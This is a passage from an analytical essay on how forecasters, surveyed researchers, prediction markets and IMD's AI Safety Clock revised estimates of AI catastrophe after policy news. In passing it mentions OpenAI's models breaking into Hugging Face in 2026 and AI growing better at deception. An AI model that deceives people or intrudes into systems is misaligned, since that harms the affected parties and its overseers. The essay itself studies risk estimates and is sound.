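| July 2025 | Liam Robins | Up from 3.38% to 8% | Method: weaker discounts after a debate |
| July 2025 | Gary Marcus | Up from "vanishingly unlikely" to about 3% | Mixed: Elon Musk's recklessness and xAI's poor control of Grok |
| December 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Up, no figure | Technical: AI had become better at reasoning and deception |
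| January 2026 | Yoshua Bengio | Down, no figure | Technical: his own research on safer AI |
| April 2026 | Author of *Have we already lost?* | More pessimistic, no figure | Mixed: five reasons, one of them about the US government |
| Summer 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Lower odds of an all-out race, no new p(doom) | None stated, but the change followed the break-in |
| August 2026 | Liam Robins | Up from 3.38% to 17.42% | Method: he replaced his discounts |
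| 2026 | Author of *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* | Up, no figure | Mixed: the break-in and OpenAI's secrecy about it |

All three revisions made mainly for political reasons lowered the estimate, and all three date from 2023. Every increase with a figure before and after was made for a technical reason or because of a change of method. Good political news may have changed more minds than bad news. But most of the people who were upset by the policy of 2025 gave no probability, so their revisions are either missing or recorded without a size.

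Robins's calculation shows how each number affects the total, but the reasons in the last column may not be why he chose those numbers. Before he wrote his first post, he already believed that the risk was between 1% and 5%, and he warned readers to be suspicious when a long argument confirms what its author already believed. A commenter suspected that he would have chosen different discounts if the result had come out higher or lower. After the debate, he raised his estimate to 8%, but his gut feeling was still about 5%.

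People may also choose an estimate for its political effect. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer asked attendees at one of his AI forums for their p(doom). Anyone answering a senator knows that a higher number may make regulation more likely. People might have the same incentive when they explain why they revised an estimate, since crediting a law for the change is a way of praising the law.

Finally, the people in the table are not typical even of those who worry about AI. Bailey and the second commenter were answering a thread that asked how people had changed their estimates, so people who hadn't changed theirs were unlikely to reply. A post saying that the writer's p(doom) is still 10% would also attract few readers. Robins accounts for three of the 17 rows, and Kokotajlo and Hinton for two each, so the table contains only 13 people, several of whom have spent years reading the same arguments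 on the same forums.

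## Whether surveys, forecasting panels and markets moved with policy news

Most of the 13 people whose revisions are on record chose to announce them. A survey also reaches people whose estimates stayed the same, so it should give a better idea of how common political revisions are. But measuring the effect of a governance event requires asking similar people the same question shortly before and after it, and hardly anyone has done this.

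### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly all also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task.

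| Outcome | 2022 (respondents) | 2023 (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% (559) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704) |

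AI Impacts first asked the question with the mean of 14.4% in 2023, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. On the two extinction questions it had asked before, the medians did not change and the means moved by about a percentage point or less.

The survey closed on 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed his executive order and eight days before the Bletchley summit opened. It was published in January 2024, so a reader who goes by that date could easily mistake the answers for reactions to both events.

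The period between the surveys includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the public alarm that led Daniel Kokotajlo to lower his estimate by 15 points that spring. The researchers' mean estimate shows no such fall. But only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. Allowing for sampling error, the change in the true mean could be anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. A five-point fall across the whole profession, the same size as Jay Bailey's, is therefore unlikely, but a two-point fall could have gone undetected.

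Technical news may also have hidden the effect of political news on the estimates. In the fourteen months between the surveys, researchers' forecasts of when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Shorter timelines should have raised some estimates of catastrophe while better news about governments lowered others.

Researchers also disagree about which policy news is good. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. A law that slows development could lower some researchers' estimates and raise others', leaving the average almost unchanged.

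Researchers' mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell most clearly on the broader question, from 14% to 9%. This fall is hard to credit to governments, because better governance should have made researchers more confident of an extremely good outcome, and they became less confident.

The wording of a question seems to affect estimates more than a year of news does. The researchers' median was 10% for a disaster caused by human inability to control AI and only 5% for one caused by AI advances of any kind, although the second category includes the first. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of unlikely events.

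The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a close copy of the first extinction question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The difference may reflect who chose to attend and the organisers' addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question, rather than a tenfold rise in alarm since American policy changed.

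AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, the first since the executive order and Bletchley. In October 2025, its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". Even a good before-and-after comparison might not show much about the effect of politics, because in 2023 the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some of them probably chose 5% as a round number for "unlikely but possible", and a summit wouldn't change that answer.

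### A group that did move in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has worked with far fewer people but asked them for their reasons. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its first large study of these risks, a tournament held from June to October 2022 with experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

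The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, so its forecasts predate most of the events in dispute. It did not establish which group to believe. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and finds the groups about equally accurate.

In April and May 2023 FRI ran a follow-up to find out why such people disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and by video, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. Lohn's example of two groups at 0.1% and 25% comes from this study.

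The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, three of the six said they did so because of the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after GPT-4.

Those three lowered their estimates from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Together they account for 3.5 points of the 4.6-point fall in the group's mean. But most of that came from the person whose estimate halved, who said politics was only part of the reason. The other two lowered the mean by 0.7 points.

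The person who halved their estimate thought a slowdown had become more likely, and mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures, probably the extinction statement of 30 May. The person who went down to 20% had fairly high hopes that people would take the risk seriously, and events exceeded those hopes. The third had left regulation almost entirely out of the original estimate and added it after thinking more deeply about the subject, which looks more like correcting an omission than reacting to news.

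These are still the best group figures for a political effect, and they match the individual revisions of that year in direction and date. They date from when governments had only begun to respond, and nobody repeated the exercise with the same people after the executive order or after Trump revoked it.

The sceptics' median barely changed, from 0.10% to 0.12%, and about as many of them raised their estimates as lowered them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, however well the government acts.

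Political expectations helped explain the gap between the groups. FRI found that the groups disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, when such AI would arrive, and what goals it might have. It also found that both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030, so members of a group may not revise their estimates independently.

### How much forecasters expected policy to change their minds

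Researchers can also ask people in advance which events would change their estimates. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters for FRI and wrote 75 questions about future events from their answers. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then assessed a selection, estimating how likely each event was and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by 2100 if it happened. The superforecasters' average initial estimate of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%.

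McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much a person could expect to learn from its answer. A score of 100% would mean learning as much as from finding out for certain whether the extinction would happen. For example, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 25% might see a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to about 6%. If their estimate would rise to about 30% without the event, a question about whether it will happen scores roughly 5%.

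The questions closest to ordinary policy scored far lower. One was whether, by 2030, either the United States and China would both be spending heavily on AI with little research collaboration, or private investment would be very high with no dominant company. It scored 0.26% with the superforecasters and 0.37% with the four experts who answered it. A popular Metaculus question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13% with the superforecasters.

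If we assume each question is equally likely to resolve either way, we can convert these scores to percentage points. A score of 0.37% then means that someone with an estimate of 17% would move about two points up or down. A score of 0.13% means that someone at 0.25% would move about 0.03 of a point. The first shift is smaller than Bailey's revision, and the second would be too small to show in any published p(doom).

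The score depends partly on how likely the event is, so a policy can score low even if it would work. For example, a treaty that would halve the risk gets a score near zero from someone who is sure that no government will sign it.

Both groups expected to react much more strongly if governments failed when the danger was obvious. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question asked whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then do too little to prevent a repeat. On average, they said this would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 23, while the experts said a combination of heavy spending on computing power, very difficult alignment and insufficient political attention by 2070 would multiply theirs by about four. Each question combines a political failure with a technical danger, so it is unclear how much of the increase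 is due to politics. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that one person's extreme answer can dominate such averages.

Their study also contains a small before-and-after comparison. The superforecasters gave their estimates in July 2023, and seven of them answered a second survey between February and May 2024. The executive order and the Bletchley summit took place between the two surveys. Five had not changed their estimates, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and one from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two increases may have been caused by events, or by the second survey itself, which made people think through detailed scenarios.

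### The expert panel of 2026

FRI's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is better suited to the question. Since 2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and it is due to run for three years. If FRI asks the panel the same question twice, a change in the answers is less likely to come from a difference in who responded.

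The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. These estimates are conditional on the speed of AI progress, not on policy, but some respondents thought rapid progress was riskier because governments would have less time to adapt. Others expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before so many people died.

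Both new figures are lower than the 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament, but this doesn't show a downward trend. The 2022 experts were different people, and nobody had asked them to assume a particular speed of progress.

The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 two days after the survey closed, but FRI did not count this because Anthropic had already released both models.

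The panel began in the summer of 2025, too late to record reactions to Trump's return or the revoked order. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the first question the panel repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040, not the probability of catastrophe. The panel's catastrophe estimates date from a few weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so if FRI asks for them again, it could find out whether they changed after the incident and the political reaction.

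### Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting sites should respond to news faster than surveys, because their users can change a forecast on the day of a summit. Metaculus, for example, combines probabilities submitted by its users. In November 2023, more than a week after the executive order and the Bletchley summit, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum looked at four Metaculus questions about AI risk. They had expected the forecast risk to fall significantly, but if anything it seemed to have risen slightly. They had only looked at the ends of the graphs, which were too coarse to show daily changes, and they asked others not to rely on the quick check for big decisions.

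The member concluded that their own enthusiasm had probably followed the media coverage more than any real change in the risk. Someone who replied disagreed and advised them to trust their first reaction over Metaculus. The reply offered several explanations for the flat lines:

- Forecasters might need more time to take in the news.
- The exact rules for settling the questions might stop them from expressing their optimism.
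- They might have expected governments to get involved already, perhaps without success.
- More pessimistic people might have joined and cancelled out a fall among the existing forecasters.

The explanation most flattering to forecasters is that they had already expected governments to act, and more data could test it. If they had counted on a lasting response, their estimates of the risk should have risen after Trump's election, unless they had expected that too. If their estimates stayed flat through both the good news and the bad, they more likely paid little attention to policy or thought it made little difference.

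Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) provides the record needed for part of this test. This series of questions, which opened on 12 August 2024, asks whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, and how the answer depends on four of the events from FRI's study. Its forecast history covers the November 2024 election, the revocation in January 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the forecasts in the weeks around those dates.

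Single readings are easier to find. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Metaculus's mean probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. A policy that removed a tenth of the AI risk would therefore lower the forecast by about 0.3 percentage points, which might not show on a chart rounded to whole percentages.

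Manifold, where people bet with play money, has also carried versions of FRI's questions. Its prices are a poor guide to small changes in the risk of extinction, and real money would not fix this. Suppose "no" costs 97 cents in a market that pays a dollar in 2100. A trader who thinks a new treaty has cut the risk from 3% to 2% has no financial reason to buy "no" and correct the price, because 97 cents invested at 4% would grow to more than $17 by 2100. Traders have even less reason to bet on extinction, because they can't collect if they are right.

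Metaculus doesn't tie up anyone's money, but its users still have to wait until 2100 to learn who was right, so they have more to gain from questions that close next month. A forecast may therefore stay flat only because few people have returned to update it.

### The AI Safety Clock

One well-known measure of AI risk responds to policy by design. The Swiss business school IMD publishes a clock on which midnight is the point where AI outside human control could do significant harm. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. That December, IMD (2024) moved it forward three minutes, citing AI agents, open-source models and closer ties between AI companies and the defence sector. By September 2025 it stood at 20 minutes to midnight, after IMD (2025) made its largest single adjustment, of four minutes. It has since reached 18 minutes to midnight.

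IMD gave mostly technical reasons for the latest reading of its *AI Safety Clock*, such as more capable models and the spread of AI agents in business. But it also cited the Trump administration's military AI strategy and its pressure on companies to remove safeguards from their models. On the clock's method page, IMD calls regulation "central" to the assessment and says its team examines national laws, international frameworks and the companies' own safety policies.

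The clock's movements can therefore show how IMD weighs a new or repealed law, but they aren't independent evidence that policy changed the risk. They can't be converted into a p(doom) either, because IMD doesn't assign a probability to a minute. The team also analyses a collection of expert opinions that includes published estimates of the probability of catastrophe. If Hinton raised his estimate after an election and the clock then moved forward, both changes might reflect only his revision.
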